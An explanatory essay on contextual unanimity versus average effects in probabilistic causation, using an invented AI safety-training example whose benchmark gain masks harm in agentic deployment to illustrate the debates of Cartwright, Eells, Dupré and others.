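# Contextual unanimity and average results: does an AI safety intervention have to help in every context?

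## What is the difference between "it works" and "it works on average"?

An AI safety intervention is a deliberate change to an AI system, or to how people use it, that aims to make harmful behaviour rarer. For example, a developer can train a model further on examples of acceptable answers, add a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation, or put a review step between the model's output and the user. People usually judge whether the change works by how much it increases the share of safe responses. That share is an average over many different situations, so it can rise even if the intervention makes things worse in some of them.

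Philosophers of causation have long disagreed about the same question. Some hold that a cause must raise the chance of its effect in every set of circumstances, a requirement called contextual unanimity. Others hold that it only has to do so across the population as a whole. The practical and philosophical questions share a few terms.

### Interventions, outcomes and benchmarks

The outcome of an intervention is whatever its testers decide to measure. For safety training, the natural choice is whether a response is safe, which might mean that the model declined to help with a burglary or deleted only the files it had permission to delete. Language models usually involve some randomness, so the same request can get a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. Testers therefore measure the rate of safe responses, such as how many out of a thousand were safe.

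Evaluators usually measure such a rate with a benchmark. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on people who use AI, defines a benchmark evaluation as an assessment of a model's outputs against a fixed test set, typically automated and without human subjects. To test an intervention with a benchmark, evaluators give the model the same requests without the intervention and then with it. A person or a second model marks each response as safe or unsafe, and the evaluators subtract the rate without the intervention from the rate with it.

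The result is given in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If the rate of safe responses rises from 80% to 92%, that is a rise of 12 percentage points. It is also a 15% increase in safe responses and a 60% cut in unsafe ones (from 20 in every hundred to 8), so a developer can choose to advertise the figure that looks best. Percentage points are the safest unit for comparing contexts because they do not depend on the starting rate.

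An effect can be positive or negative, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids the popular word "uplift" as its main label. The word presupposes that access to AI improves people's performance, but an experiment may find no change or a decline. The name "safety training" has the same problem, since it describes what the developers hope for.

### The barometer and the storm

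A higher rate of safe responses with the intervention than without it does not necessarily mean that the intervention caused the difference. The reason has nothing to do with AI.

David Hume defined a cause as an object that its effect always follows. The definition fails for most causes of practical interest, because plenty of smokers never develop lung cancer. Probabilistic theories of causation ask for less. Their central idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) sets it out, is that a cause changes the probability of its effect. Smoking qualifies because smokers are likelier to develop lung cancer than non-smokers, whatever happens to any one smoker. With C for the supposed cause and E for the effect, the simplest version of the theory says that C causes E just in case

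P(E | C) > P(E | not C)

In words: the probability of E where C is present is higher than the probability of E where C is absent.

A barometer is a counterexample to this version. When the air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. A storm is therefore much more probable after the mercury has fallen than after it has stayed put, so the inequality holds. But the falling mercury does not cause the storm. The drop in air pressure causes both, and drawing the mercury down by hand would not produce a storm. The inequality also cannot show which way causation runs, because it is symmetric: if C raises the probability of E, then E raises the probability of C. By the simple theory, the storm would equally count as the cause of the falling mercury.

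The solution is to compare only days with the same air pressure. When the pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely where the barometer is stuck as where it registers the drop. When the pressure is steady, the barometer's reading also makes no difference to the chance of a storm. The barometer's apparent influence disappears once the pressure is held fixed. Hans Reichenbach, whose posthumous 1956 book contains the first fully developed probabilistic theory of causation, described this by saying that the air pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm.

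The same lesson applies to any supposed cause C of an effect E. To find out what C does to E, we compare cases with and without C while holding fixed the other factors that affect E. A background context is one fixed combination of those factors. For a language model, the factors would include the language of the request, the type of task and the software around the model. One background context, roughly described, is "a cooking question in Portuguese, typed into a plain chat window".

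The rule has an exception, which is that the comparison must not hold fixed anything the cause itself brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smoking causing lung cancer only through tar in the lungs. Smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar would then have the same risk, so a researcher who held the tar fixed would conclude that smoking is harmless. Similarly, if safety training works by making a model better at recognising dangerous requests, a comparison limited to requests the model recognised both with and without the training will miss most of what the training did.

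Nobody can list every factor that affects an outcome, so experimenters usually assign the treatment at random instead. With enough participants, each background context should appear about equally often in the treated and untreated groups, so a difference in outcomes between the groups points to the treatment. But this balance isn't guaranteed in any single trial. Deaton and Cartwright (2017), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, complain that researchers regularly forget this and write as though randomisation had equalised everything except the treatment.

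A benchmark can match contexts more exactly than a clinical trial can, because evaluators can give the same requests to the trained and untrained models, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. But using the same requests does not make the mix of contexts realistic. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review for practising physicians, explains that random assignment makes a comparison between treatments fair, while estimating a treatment's effect in a population requires random sampling from that population. Trials almost never sample this way, because they enrol whichever eligible patients arrive at the clinic. Benchmarks have a similar weakness when developers write or collect test items without sampling them from real use.

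### One safety training, two averages

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a model a round of safety training and measures its rate of safe responses before and after. The three contexts measured are chat in English, chat in other languages, and tool-using agents, where the model can also run programs, edit files or send messages on a user's behalf. All the figures in the table are invented.

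| Background context (invented figures) | Safe responses without training | Safe responses with training | Context-specific effect | Share of benchmark | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 80% | 92% | +12 points | 70% | 20% |
| Chat in other languages | 70% | 74% | +4 points | 20% | 20% |
| Tool-using agents | 75% | 65% | −10 points | 10% | 60% |

A context-specific effect is the outcome rate with the intervention minus the rate without it, inside one background context. Papineau (1985) supposes that 90% of people with a streptococcal infection recover after taking penicillin, but only 10% of those over seventy. The drug could still help people over seventy. If only 2% of them recovered without it, it would have multiplied their chances by five. Likewise, in the invented example, the untrained model is safer as an agent (75%) than in chat in other languages (70%),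 but these rates alone don't show what the training does in either context.

The three contexts in the invented example are broad. "English chat" covers homework and medical questions, short conversations and very long ones, and the training might affect each of these differently. The example treats each context as uniform, but real contexts rarely are.

The average effect adds up the context-specific effects after multiplying each by its context's share of cases:

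average effect = sum over all contexts of (share of the context × effect in the context)

The shares together are the mix of contexts. In the invented benchmark, English chat supplies 70% of the test items, chat in other languages 20% and agents 10%. This gives

0.70 × 12 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.10 × (−10) = 8.4 + 0.8 − 1.0 = +8.2 points

The developer's customers use the model differently. Most of their traffic comes from agents, and the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%:

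0.20 × 12 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.60 × (−10) = 2.4 + 0.8 − 6.0 = −2.8 points

Out of a thousand benchmark items, the untrained model handles 775 safely and the trained model handles 857, a gain of 82, or 8.2 percentage points. Out of a thousand real cases, the untrained model handles 750 safely and the trained model handles 722. The developer sees an improvement on the benchmark, but the trained model produces 28 fewer safe responses per thousand in the product that the training was supposed to protect.

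No one has made an arithmetical mistake here, and the training does exactly the same thing in each context both times. Only the shares differ. (Nor is this a Simpson's reversal, where every subgroup points one way and the combined figures point the other; in the invented example the subgroups disagree among themselves.)

The mistake in the barometer example is a separate one, which the invented figures can also show. Suppose the training had no effect, and the developer gave the trained version to English-speaking chat users and left all other chat users on the old one. The trained version would return 80% safe responses and the untrained version 70%. A careless analyst would credit the training with a 10-point difference that came entirely from language. Holding the context fixed removes this error, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between +8.2 and −2.8, because both figures come from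 comparisons that already held the context fixed.

### What an average leaves out

Very different interventions can have the same average effect. *Causal quartets* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses this and comes with a software package for drawing contrasting patterns of effects that all have the same mean. The invented benchmark would also have shown +8.2 points for a training that added 8.2 points in every context, or for one that added about 11.7 points in English chat and nothing elsewhere. A developer who sees only the average cannot tell these apart from the training that harms agents. With the agent-heavy traffic of the invented deployment, the uniform training would yield +8.2 points, the English-chat training about +2.3, and the training that harms agents −2.8.

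Kravitz, Duan and Braslow (2004), in *Evidence-Based Medicine, Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects, and the Trouble with Averages*, argue that the average result of a clinical trial can conceal a mixture of substantial benefits for some patients, little benefit for many and harm for a few. One of the 33 recommendations in the 2026 guidelines for AI trials is to plan for such differences, because "mean effects can mask harm to subgroups". The guidelines' glossary adds that an average near zero is compatible with large gains and large losses. Both works are about people, patients in one case and users of AI in the other, so their evidence does not show that safety interventions on models behave this way. An average over prompts can hide the same kind of differences as an average over patients, but how often this matters for AI has to be measured.

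A positive average means that the training helps in at least one context, because numbers that are all zero or negative cannot average above zero. According to *Randomised trials in context*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright similarly holds that a successful medical trial gives good evidence that the treatment helped some participants. The claim that it will help anyone in a different population needs further evidence.

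### Meaning and action

Suppose somebody asks the developer in the invented example whether the safety training makes the model safer. The benchmark team has grounds for saying yes, the deployment team has grounds for saying no, and an engineer who looks at the table might reply that the question is badly put. They agree on every figure in the table but disagree about what the causal claim means. It could mean that the training raises the rate of safe responses in every context, or that it does so on balance, in which case somebody has to specify the mix of contexts. Philosophers have not settled this question for causes in general. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues that probabilistic theories of causation fall short and offers a different theory.

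The developer also has to decide whether to ship the trained model, so it needs to know what evidence would justify acting on the claim, which may depend on who is asking. *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology*, a review of trials that study a single patient at a time, points out that regulators have a legitimate concern with average effects, whereas a physician typically wants to know which treatment is effective for the patient being treated. A company that runs only agents is in the physician's position. The relevant figure for that company in the invented table is −10, which can't be read off either average.

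Agreeing on what "cause" means would not settle whether to use the training. The developer could reject the unqualified claim that the training makes the model safer and still use it for chat alone. It could also accept that the training makes the model safer on balance but decide not to use it, because an agent that deletes the wrong files does more damage than a bad answer in chat.

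## What does contextual unanimity require of a cause?

Under contextual unanimity, the invented safety training makes the model safer only if it raises the chance of a safe response in every background context. It lowers that chance when the model works as an agent, so the unqualified claim that the training makes the model safer is false, regardless of the benchmark average. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright set out an influential version of this standard in 1979, and Ellery Eells developed it most fully in *Probabilistic Causality* (1991). John Dupré, one of its critics, gave it its name.

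### The formal condition

Elliott Sober states the condition in the first half of a two-part paper, Sober and Papineau, *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*. C is a positive cause of E in a population if and only if

P(E | C and B) > P(E | not-C and B), for every background context B

In the invented example, C means that the model has had the safety training, not-C that it hasn't, and E that its response is safe. The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability of a safe response, given that the model has had the training and the request belongs to context B. The inequality must hold for every context B, and the claim is false if it fails in even one. In the invented table, it holds in two contexts (92% against 80%, and 74% against 70%) but fails in a third (65% against 75%).

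P is an objective chance, not a count from one test. Hitchcock (1993) reports in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* that Eells reluctantly read it as the frequency with which E would occur in an endless run of populations of the same type. Forty safe responses out of fifty are evidence about this frequency, but more testing could change the estimate.

C and E are also kinds of event, so the condition doesn't settle what caused any single outcome. In Sober's example, a smoker called Harry has a heart attack. If smoking raised some people's risk and lowered other people's, it would not be a positive cause in the population as a whole, but it could still have caused Harry's heart attack. Likewise, training that fails the condition may still have prevented a particular unsafe answer.

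### Which factors to hold fixed

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, proposed that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every situation that is uniform in all the other causal factors. Her example of smoking and heart disease shows why she splits a population into such contexts. Suppose smokers exercise more than non-smokers, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking damages it. Smokers could then have fewer heart attacks than non-smokers, although smoking raises the risk both among people who exercise and among people who don't. The harm shows only when we compare people with the same exercise habits.

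To build the contexts, we list every other factor that independently promotes or prevents E and treat each possible combination as a separate context. Three yes-or-no factors give eight contexts, and ten give 1,024.

A list of independent causes can still leave out a factor that matters. In *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, Twardy and Korb (2004) mention a poison with a perfect antidote. The antidote does nothing for people who haven't taken the poison, so by the strict condition it isn't a cause of survival, and the list would leave it out. We would then group people the poison kills with people it cannot harm. Eells argued in *Probabilistic Causal Interaction* that the theory needs extra care with factors that interact in this way. Dupré (1990), replying to Eells in *Probabilistic Causality*, describes the change as requiring us to hold interacting factors fixed even if they neither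 cause nor prevent the effect themselves.

The list leaves out effects of C that lie on the way to E, such as the tar in smokers' lungs. Cartwright's general reason is that fixing an intermediate step makes the probability of E misleadingly high where the step occurs and misleadingly low where it doesn't. If these steps are left free to vary, the comparison measures the net result of every route from C to E. *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* (Glynn 2011) discusses a well-known case in which two routes work in opposite directions. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is a fairly potent cause of thrombosis, so the pills might not raise a woman's overall risk.

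Cartwright admits that her rule for leaving out intermediate steps is too strong. It excludes any factor that C can cause, even when something else caused it. Suppose the invented training sometimes makes the model ask the user for confirmation. Under her rule, we could not hold these requests fixed even when the surrounding software had produced them.

Hitchcock's account of Eells also leaves the effects of E out of the factors held fixed. For example, an unsafe response may lead to a complaint. If we looked only at cases with complaints, we would mostly be comparing unsafe responses with each other.

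Irrelevant factors do not belong on the list either. Cartwright's example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women. Comparing men and women who applied to the same department makes sense, because applying to a popular department makes rejection more likely. But if the gap in admission rates disappeared only among applicants with equal roller-skating ability, the university would have no defence.

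Anyone who follows these instructions must already know a good deal about what causes E. Cartwright accepts this. Because the word "cause" appears on both sides of her condition, she claims only that it restricts which causal claims are compatible with which statistics, not that it defines causation in terms of probability. Glynn describes an alternative for single events that avoids this circularity by holding fixed the history before C occurred. This leaves the effects of C free to vary without anyone having to identify them, but it assumes that causes always come before their effects.

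### Raised somewhere, lowered nowhere

The strict condition has odd results. It implies that striking matches does not cause them to light, because striking a match makes no difference where there is no oxygen. Twardy and Korb add that a firing squad would not cause its victims' deaths, because in one context the prisoner is about to die of a heart attack anyway.

Brian Skyrms proposed a weaker condition in *Causal Necessity* (1980). C must raise the probability of E in at least one context and lower it in none:

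P(E | C and B) ≥ P(E | not-C and B) for every B, with > for at least one B

Matches and firing squads both pass this test. Sober calls Skyrms's version more plausible but uses the strict version because his arguments apply equally to both.

The two versions differ only on factors that help in some contexts and make no difference in others. In the invented example, one of the alternative trainings added about 11.7 points in English chat and nothing elsewhere, so it meets Skyrms's condition but not the strict one. The training that harms agents meets neither condition.

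Contexts with no room for improvement raise a similar problem. If a model already gave safe responses every time in one context, no training could raise the rate there, so by the strict condition no training could make that model safer. Cartwright amended her condition to allow for contexts in which the probability of E is 1 with or without C, but she had no natural way to handle contexts in which the highest possible probability is below 1.

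Skyrms's version does not help when the effect changes sign. In Cartwright's example, swallowing an acid poison may kill a person, and so may swallowing an alkali poison, but swallowing both may have no effect on survival. The acid is a remedy for someone who has already taken the alkali. Cartwright solves this by making the causes more specific. Acid without alkali causes death, and so does alkali without acid, but the two together do not. In the invented example, the corresponding claim would be that safety training without tool use makes the model safer.

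Cartwright argues that we can't always make something count as a cause by mentioning only the contexts where it works. Some other factor must be present in exactly the contexts where the effect fails, and that factor must itself pass the test for a cause. She concedes that interactions need considerably more discussion.

### Eells's classes and populations

Eells divided the population instead of changing the cause. On his view, causation is a relation between a cause, an effect and a population. The claim "Safety training makes the model safer" is therefore incomplete until it specifies a population, such as "among chat users" or "among all users".

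He sorted factors into four classes. A factor is positive for an effect in a population if it raises the effect's probability in every context there, and negative if it lowers it in every context. It is neutral if it makes no difference in any of them, as with the barometer and the storm once we hold air pressure fixed. The remaining factors are mixed. The invented training belongs to three different classes in three populations:

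| Population (invented figures) | Context-specific effects | Eells's class |
|---|---|---|
| All users | +12, +4 and −10 points | Mixed |
| Chat users | +12 and +4 points | Positive |
| Users of agents | −10 points | Negative |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* treats smoking in the same way. It supposes that smoking protects people with a rare gene against lung cancer. Smoking would then be a mixed cause of lung cancer in the whole population, a positive cause among people without the gene, and a negative cause among people with it.

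Authors define "mixed" differently. In Hitchcock's account of Eells, a factor is mixed whenever its relation to the effect differs between contexts. This puts the training that helps only in English chat in the same class as the training that harms agents. Twardy and Korb reserve the word for factors that raise the probability of the effect in some contexts and lower it in others, which is more useful to anyone worried about harm.

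A cause's class does not depend on how common each context is. Among all users, the invented training is classed as mixed both on the benchmark, where its average effect is +8.2 points, and in deployment, where the average is −2.8. Eells wanted this stability. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, quotes Eells's dismissal of the average effect as "a sorry excuse for a causal concept" and gives the usual explanation that Eells was looking for causal laws, which shouldn't depend on how common background factors are.

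Defenders of unanimity still had a use for averages, which give the size of an effect, while the cause's class gives its direction. Sober measures the strength of a cause by averaging its effects across contexts, each weighted by the probability of its context. The average effect of the invented training is calculated the same way. Among the chat users in the invented deployment, half of whom write in English, the training is a positive cause with a strength of 8 points.

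Deciding which population a case belongs to can be difficult. Eells specified both a particular population and a type to which it belongs, and the type determines which other factors count. For example, all of a developer's customers might happen to use chat in a given month. That month's traffic includes no contexts in which the invented training does harm if we class it as "chat traffic", but if we class it as "traffic from this developer's customers", we may have to include agents, because those customers could have run them.

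Weinberger objects that whenever a factor works only for people with some further characteristic, Eells can restore unanimity by treating those people as a separate population. Weinberger grants that dividing a population is often informative, but argues that doing so to save unanimity is useful only to someone already convinced that a cause must have one unambiguous role in a population.

A debate in evolutionary biology shows how far the dividing might have to go. Sober and Richard Lewontin had argued that a unit of selection, the thing natural selection acts on, should make a contribution to fitness that does not depend on context. Glennan (2001), in *Contextual Unanimity and the Units of Selection Problem*, treats this as a case of contextual unanimity and argues that the general principle is widely accepted but wrong. Because a gene's effect on reproduction depends on many other genes,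 Glennan argues, only the entire genome would pass the test. Twardy and Korb are content with that result.

### Chains of causes

Unanimity also helps when we reason from one causal claim to another. Sober and Cartwright both point out that, for general causal claims, C can cause D and D can cause E without C causing E. Eells and Sober (1983) proved in *Probabilistic Causality and the Question of Transitivity* that we can infer that C causes E from the other two claims if D screens off C from E, meaning that once we know whether D has occurred, C makes no further difference to the chance of E.

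The reasoning is simple if both links hold across the same contexts. Where D screens off C from E, C can change the chance of E only by changing how often D occurs. Within each context, then,

effect of C on E = (effect of C on D) × (effect of D on E)

If both effects on the right are positive in every context, so is their product, and C is a positive cause of E.

Average effects do not give the same guarantee. Suppose a different training method makes a model more cautious, mainly when it works as an agent. Suppose also that caution makes the model much safer in chat but slightly less safe as an agent, because it may abandon a job with half the files moved. On average, the training increases caution, and caution increases safety. But most of the added caution occurs in agentic work, where it does harm, so the training can still reduce safety overall. In that case, a developer who measured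 each link separately, and only on average, would wrongly conclude that the training improves safety.

### Acting without knowing the context

The best case for contextual unanimity is practical. Cartwright begins her paper with a letter from TIAA, which insures college teachers. The company told her that its policyholders live longer on average than people insured by ordinary commercial companies, but that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. She argues that only causal laws can separate effective strategies, such as giving up smoking, from ineffective ones, such as buying the policy.

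Her test for an effective strategy allows for ignorance of the context. Somebody deciding whether to smoke may not yet know whether they will take up exercise. In that case, Cartwright weights each context by its probability and calls C an effective strategy for E if

sum over contexts of P(E | C and B) × P(B) > sum over contexts of P(E | B) × P(B)

If C raises the probability of E in every context, the left-hand side is larger whatever the weights are. Cartwright concludes that introducing such a cause is an effective strategy "in any situation".

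Suppose the developer in the invented example sells its trained model only for chat, to companies whose customers might write in any language. The average effect for each company must lie between +4 and +12 points, so the developer can promise an improvement without knowing the company's mix of languages. If it sells to all users, the average could be anywhere from −10 to +12 points, and a buyer who doesn't know where they fall in that range can't rely on the claim that "it makes the model safer". Skyrms's weaker condition supports the weaker promise that the training will never reduce the rate of safe responses, and will raise it if there is any chance of a context in which the training helps.

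However, Cartwright's test is a weighted average. By that test, the invented training is an effective strategy for the benchmark's mix of contexts but an ineffective one for the mix in deployment, although in both it helps in some contexts and hurts in others. Somebody who knows the mix can therefore act on the average without unanimity. Cartwright also sets aside how desirable the outcomes are, so the test only shows whether a strategy makes a result more likely, which is not enough for a decision rule.

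Twardy and Korb doubt that unanimity is much use even to people who don't know their context. They say it is attractive because we only have to find the factors that affect the direction of an effect, and can ignore those that affect its size. But they argue that size matters, since a treatment that raises one group's chance of survival by 300% and another's by 5% is not doing the same thing for both. They add that, outside microphysics, the factors that fix an effect's direction are no easier to find than those that fix its size. The promise to chat users has this weakness too, because it assumes that the training has a uniform effect within English chat and within chat in other languages. If the training did harm in some unnoticed kind of conversation, it would be a mixed cause among chat users as well. People also say without hesitation that smoking causes cancer, though no one knows that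 it raises the risk in every possible context.

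## Does one harmful context defeat a causal claim?

Dupré first used the example of smoking to attack contextual unanimity in *Probabilistic Causality Emancipated* (1984). Eells replied in 1987, and Dupré answered him in 1990. Suppose that smoking multiplies the chance of lung cancer by twelve on average, but protects a small minority of people because of their physical constitution. By the unanimity standard, the claim that smoking causes lung cancer would then be false. It would also be false by Skyrms's weaker standard, because smoking would lower the chance of cancer in one context.

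Dupré adds that, in practice, nobody could rule out such a minority. If its existence would make it false that smoking causes lung cancer, we have no good reason to believe that smoking does. He remarks that philosophy would then have vindicated the tobacco industry's apologists.

The objection appeals to how people use the word "cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaces the unusual constitution with a very rare gene, and says that discovering the gene would be unlikely to make us give up the claim about smoking. That seems right for a rare gene, but it is less obvious for the invented safety training, which does harm in a context that makes up 60% of deployment. Anyone who rejects unanimity therefore has to say how much harm is compatible with a causal claim.

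### A fair sample

Dupré's alternative is that C causes E if C raises the probability of E in a fair sample, meaning a sample in which the relevant factors are as common as in the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes this as

sum over contexts of P(E | C and B) × P(B) > sum over contexts of P(E | not-C and B) × P(B)

The left side minus the right side is the average effect. In the invented benchmark, the left side is 85.7% and the right side is 77.5%, so the training causes safe responses there. In deployment, the left side is 72.2% and the right side is 75%, so the training prevents safe responses.

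This rule differs from the simple theory that failed on the barometer in how it weights contexts. A raw comparison of smokers with non-smokers weights each context by how common it is among smokers on one side and among non-smokers on the other. If smokers exercise more, the two sides have different weights, and exercise can create a difference that smoking did not cause. Dupré's formula uses the same weight, P(B), on both sides, so the 10-point gap between English chat and chat in other languages would not count as an effect of a useless training, even if mostly English speakers got the trained model.

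Dupré did not explain at first how to apply the rule to people who already smoke. Eells worked out a version in order to criticise it. In Eells's version, we choose a group of smokers and a group of non-smokers so that, in both, the other known causes of heart attacks are as common as in the general population, and then compare the two groups' rates of heart attack. Dupré replied that this version satisfied him, even though it did not satisfy Eells.

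Dupré contrasts his method with a similar proposal by Ronald Giere, who would adjust the non-smokers until they resembled the smokers. The two methods can disagree when an effect varies between contexts, because Giere's measures the effect on the kind of people who smoke and Dupré's measures it on everyone. If nearly all the users of the hypothetical trained model were English speakers in chat, Giere's method would give close to +12 points, while Dupré's would still give −2.8 for the whole deployment.

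*Causal Generalizations and Good Advice* (2001) asks how many people smoking could protect before it stopped being true that smoking causes lung cancer. The fair-sample rule gives an exact answer. Let r be the average rise in the probability of the effect among the cases where C raises it, d the average fall among the cases where C lowers it, and s the share of cases where C lowers it. The average effect is positive when (1 − s) × r is greater than s × d, which means

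s < r / (r + d)

In the invented deployment, chat users gain 8 points on average and agent users lose 10. By Dupré's rule, the training causes safe responses as long as agents make up less than 8/18 (about 44%) of the traffic. If agent users lost only 1 point, the limit would be 8/9 (about 89%). The training could then make the model less safe in almost nine cases out of ten and still count as a cause of safe responses. Few people would say without qualification that such training makes the model safer. Dupré's rule fits ordinary usage when the exceptions are rare, but it also applies when they are the majority.

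### What a controlled experiment can establish

Dupré chose averages because he regards a controlled experiment as the clearest case of good evidence for a probabilistic cause. He says the ideal study of whether smoking causes lung cancer would pick a large number of infants at random and make half of them smoke all their lives. This would be monstrous, but it would provide good evidence, even though it would measure only an average effect. According to Dupré, a believer in unanimity must therefore say that the experiment gives no information about what smoking causes in the population.

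He softens this in a footnote, saying that a positive average would at least show that smoking does not prevent cancer in the population as a whole, and that it causes cancer in some part of it. In Eells's terms, the result would show that smoking is either a positive or a mixed factor, but not which, and Dupré does not find this "exciting news".

The premise is sound. Cartwright (2022), in *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, accepts that a randomised trial establishes only the average effect in the enrolled population, although her own 1979 condition required unanimity. Recording more about the participants helps only up to a point, because each subgroup's result is still an average over unrecorded differences.

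But a claim can be hard to confirm and still be what people mean. The experiment shows that Eells's standard is demanding, which he could admit. He could say that the trial established an average effect but not whether smoking was a positive factor. The argument against him is stronger if we think that a large, well-run trial can show that a drug cures a disease. On his view, the trial could not show this without further evidence about every kind of patient.

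### More contexts than people

With n yes-or-no factors, there are 2^n contexts. Dupré put the human population at roughly 2^31, or 2.1 billion, and thought it highly likely that as many as 31 factors affect the chance of a heart attack. Contexts would then hold about one person on average, and many would be empty. A context with one person doesn't allow a comparison between smoking and not smoking. With today's population of about eight billion, the argument requires 33 factors rather than 31, which hardly weakens it.

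A defender of unanimity might count only contexts that contain actual people. Dupré answers that the birth of a single baby with a unique constitution could then make it false that smoking causes lung cancer. The defender could instead interpret probabilities as frequencies in an endless imaginary population, as Eells reluctantly did. Every context would then have a definite probability, and having too few actual people in a context would be only a practical problem. Dupré grants that this position is possible, but he finds it intolerable for causal laws to be so far removed from anything we could investigate.

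His own formula also adds up 2^n terms. However, researchers can estimate the total without estimating each term. Weinberger gives an example in which exercise cuts the risk of heart disease by 20 percentage points for people with a family history of the disease and by 10 points for everyone else. If a quarter of the population has such a history, the average effect is

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5 points

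Researchers who never asked about family history would still get about 12.5 from a large sample if they chose people at random with respect to it and nothing else distorted the comparison. Random sampling can't establish unanimity in the same way, because one overlooked context can make the claim false. Where researchers can't randomise, Dupré too has to divide people by known and suspected causes, and he admits that missing one can lead to the wrong answer.

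The counting argument therefore shows that averages are much easier to know, but the effects within contexts may still be real and important. A patient deciding whether to take a drug would rather know its effect on people like them, however few there are, than its average effect.

### Smokers who exercise

Eells's main reply was that the smoking objection leaves out the population, which he considered part of any causal claim. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer can then be true of people without the protective constitution, though not of everyone. A defender of unanimity can add that ordinary speakers mean the large majority of people when they say that smoking causes cancer.

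Dupré agrees that a causal claim needs a population, but he thinks Eells's populations are too narrow. We would have to discover every factor that reverses the effect before we knew whom the claim was about, so we would almost never know. Dupré wants to make claims about populations that we can identify beforehand. He also sees no contradiction in saying that smoking causes cancer in a population and prevents it in part of that population. Finding the protected group might be very valuable, but he says it would be "a supplementation, not a refutation" of the claim about the whole population.

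An exception does not defeat a causal claim about an average, but it does defeat a claim about every kind of person in the population, and "smoking causes lung cancer" could mean either. A company that ran only agents could reasonably feel misled if it bought the invented model because the seller said "the training makes it safer". Dupré would have to say that the seller's claim was true of the benchmark population and that the buyer belonged to a different one.

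Eells used his own example against the fair sample. Suppose smoking lowers the risk of heart attack in people who exercise and raises it in people who don't. (In Cartwright's earlier example, smoking harmed both groups, and its correlation with exercise hid the harm.) By Dupré's rule, smoking causes heart attacks if few people exercise and prevents them if enough people do, which Eells thought unacceptable.

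Dupré accepts the result but says it isn't surprising. If human biochemistry had been different, smoking might have protected everyone's heart. He sees no reason why the effects of smoking could depend on our biochemistry but not on our exercise habits.

The comparison overlooks that a person's biochemistry affects what smoking does to that person, while in Eells's example other people's exercise does not. If half the country started exercising, the average effect of smoking would change, but its effect on those who still didn't exercise would not. Similarly, if the share of agents in deployment fell from 60% to 40%, the invented training would go from harmful to beneficial on average, though agents would still do 10 points worse with it. Eells's approach is therefore better for explaining what the training does, but predicting the total number of safe responses requires Dupré's figure.

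Dupré also objects to how Eells defines populations. Eells divides people by factors that reverse an effect but lets factors that only strengthen or weaken it vary. Dupré finds this distinction arbitrary and says that anyone serious about unanimity should insist on populations in which the effect has the same size as well as the same direction. He meant this as a criticism, since such populations would presumably be tiny.

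### Evidence and meaning

Eells also accused Dupré of confusing what a causal claim means with how we find out whether it is true. The accusation is understandable, since a sample is something researchers collect. Dupré admits that his wording invited this reading but says he was mainly discussing what causation is. The formula supports him, because it refers to probabilities and to how common each context is in the population, and whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone drawing a sample.

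Dupré then turns the accusation around, arguing that dividing people into contexts is the part that belongs to research methods. If we can't assign smoking at random, we compare smokers and non-smokers who are alike in other factors we know or suspect are relevant, and weight each comparison by the size of the group. This is the best available approximation to a fair sample, and it doesn't require each group to be uniform. Dupré's general principle is that our metaphysical views should be no stronger than we need to make sense of what we know and how we came to know it. Experiments establish averages, so he sees no need for causal laws that go beyond them.

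The principle is open to doubt, because a rare protective gene would affect its carriers even if no experiment had yet given anyone reason to think it exists. Twardy and Korb similarly argue that a scientific explanation that omits unknown causes may turn out to be wrong, and that scientists then replace it with one that includes them.

Dupré says his most fundamental disagreement with unanimity theorists is about whether a complete list of causes exists. They assume that, once we hold enough factors fixed, a cause will always affect the outcome in the same direction. Dupré calls this assumption "covert determinism" and sees no reason to believe it. For all we know, he says, the outcomes that interest us have infinitely many causes.

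This led to a dispute about laws. Dupré had suggested that laws of nature might depend on contingent facts about the populations they apply to, such as how many people exercise. Eells thought this was only trivially true, because it concerned laws derived from more fundamental ones. Dupré answered that Eells had defined all probabilistic causation in terms of particular populations, so by Eells's reasoning every probabilistic causal law would be merely derivative, including the laws of biology and economics.

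### A dispute about a word?

Hitchcock, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that Dupré and Eells were mostly arguing about how to use the word "cause". He takes the basic notion to be causal relevance, which requires only that C change the probability of E in at least one context. Dupré and Eells don't seem to disagree about which factors are relevant, but Dupré counts as causes many factors that Eells would call mixed.

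Hitchcock also points out that Eells, in his 1991 book, proposed the difference between the two sides of Dupré's inequality as a measure of the "average degree of causal significance". Given the invented table, Eells and Dupré would compute the same context-specific effects and the same averages. According to Weinberger, Hitchcock says elsewhere that they chose different words because Dupré was interested in what is useful to policymakers and Eells in causal laws.

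This diagnosis fits the smoking gene example well. People can agree on whom smoking harms, whom it protects, and how many people are in each group, and still disagree about the general causal claim. The diagnosis doesn't fit the argument about a complete list of causes, because how people use a word doesn't affect whether such a list exists.

### Demanding more than unanimity

Twardy and Korb adopt the requirement that Dupré had offered as a criticism. They think unanimity is too lenient and propose replacing it with objective homogeneity. A context is objectively homogeneous if no further property that we could in principle work out beforehand would change the probability of the effect within it. A causal claim should apply to one such context at a time, and C is relevant there only if it changes the probability of E.

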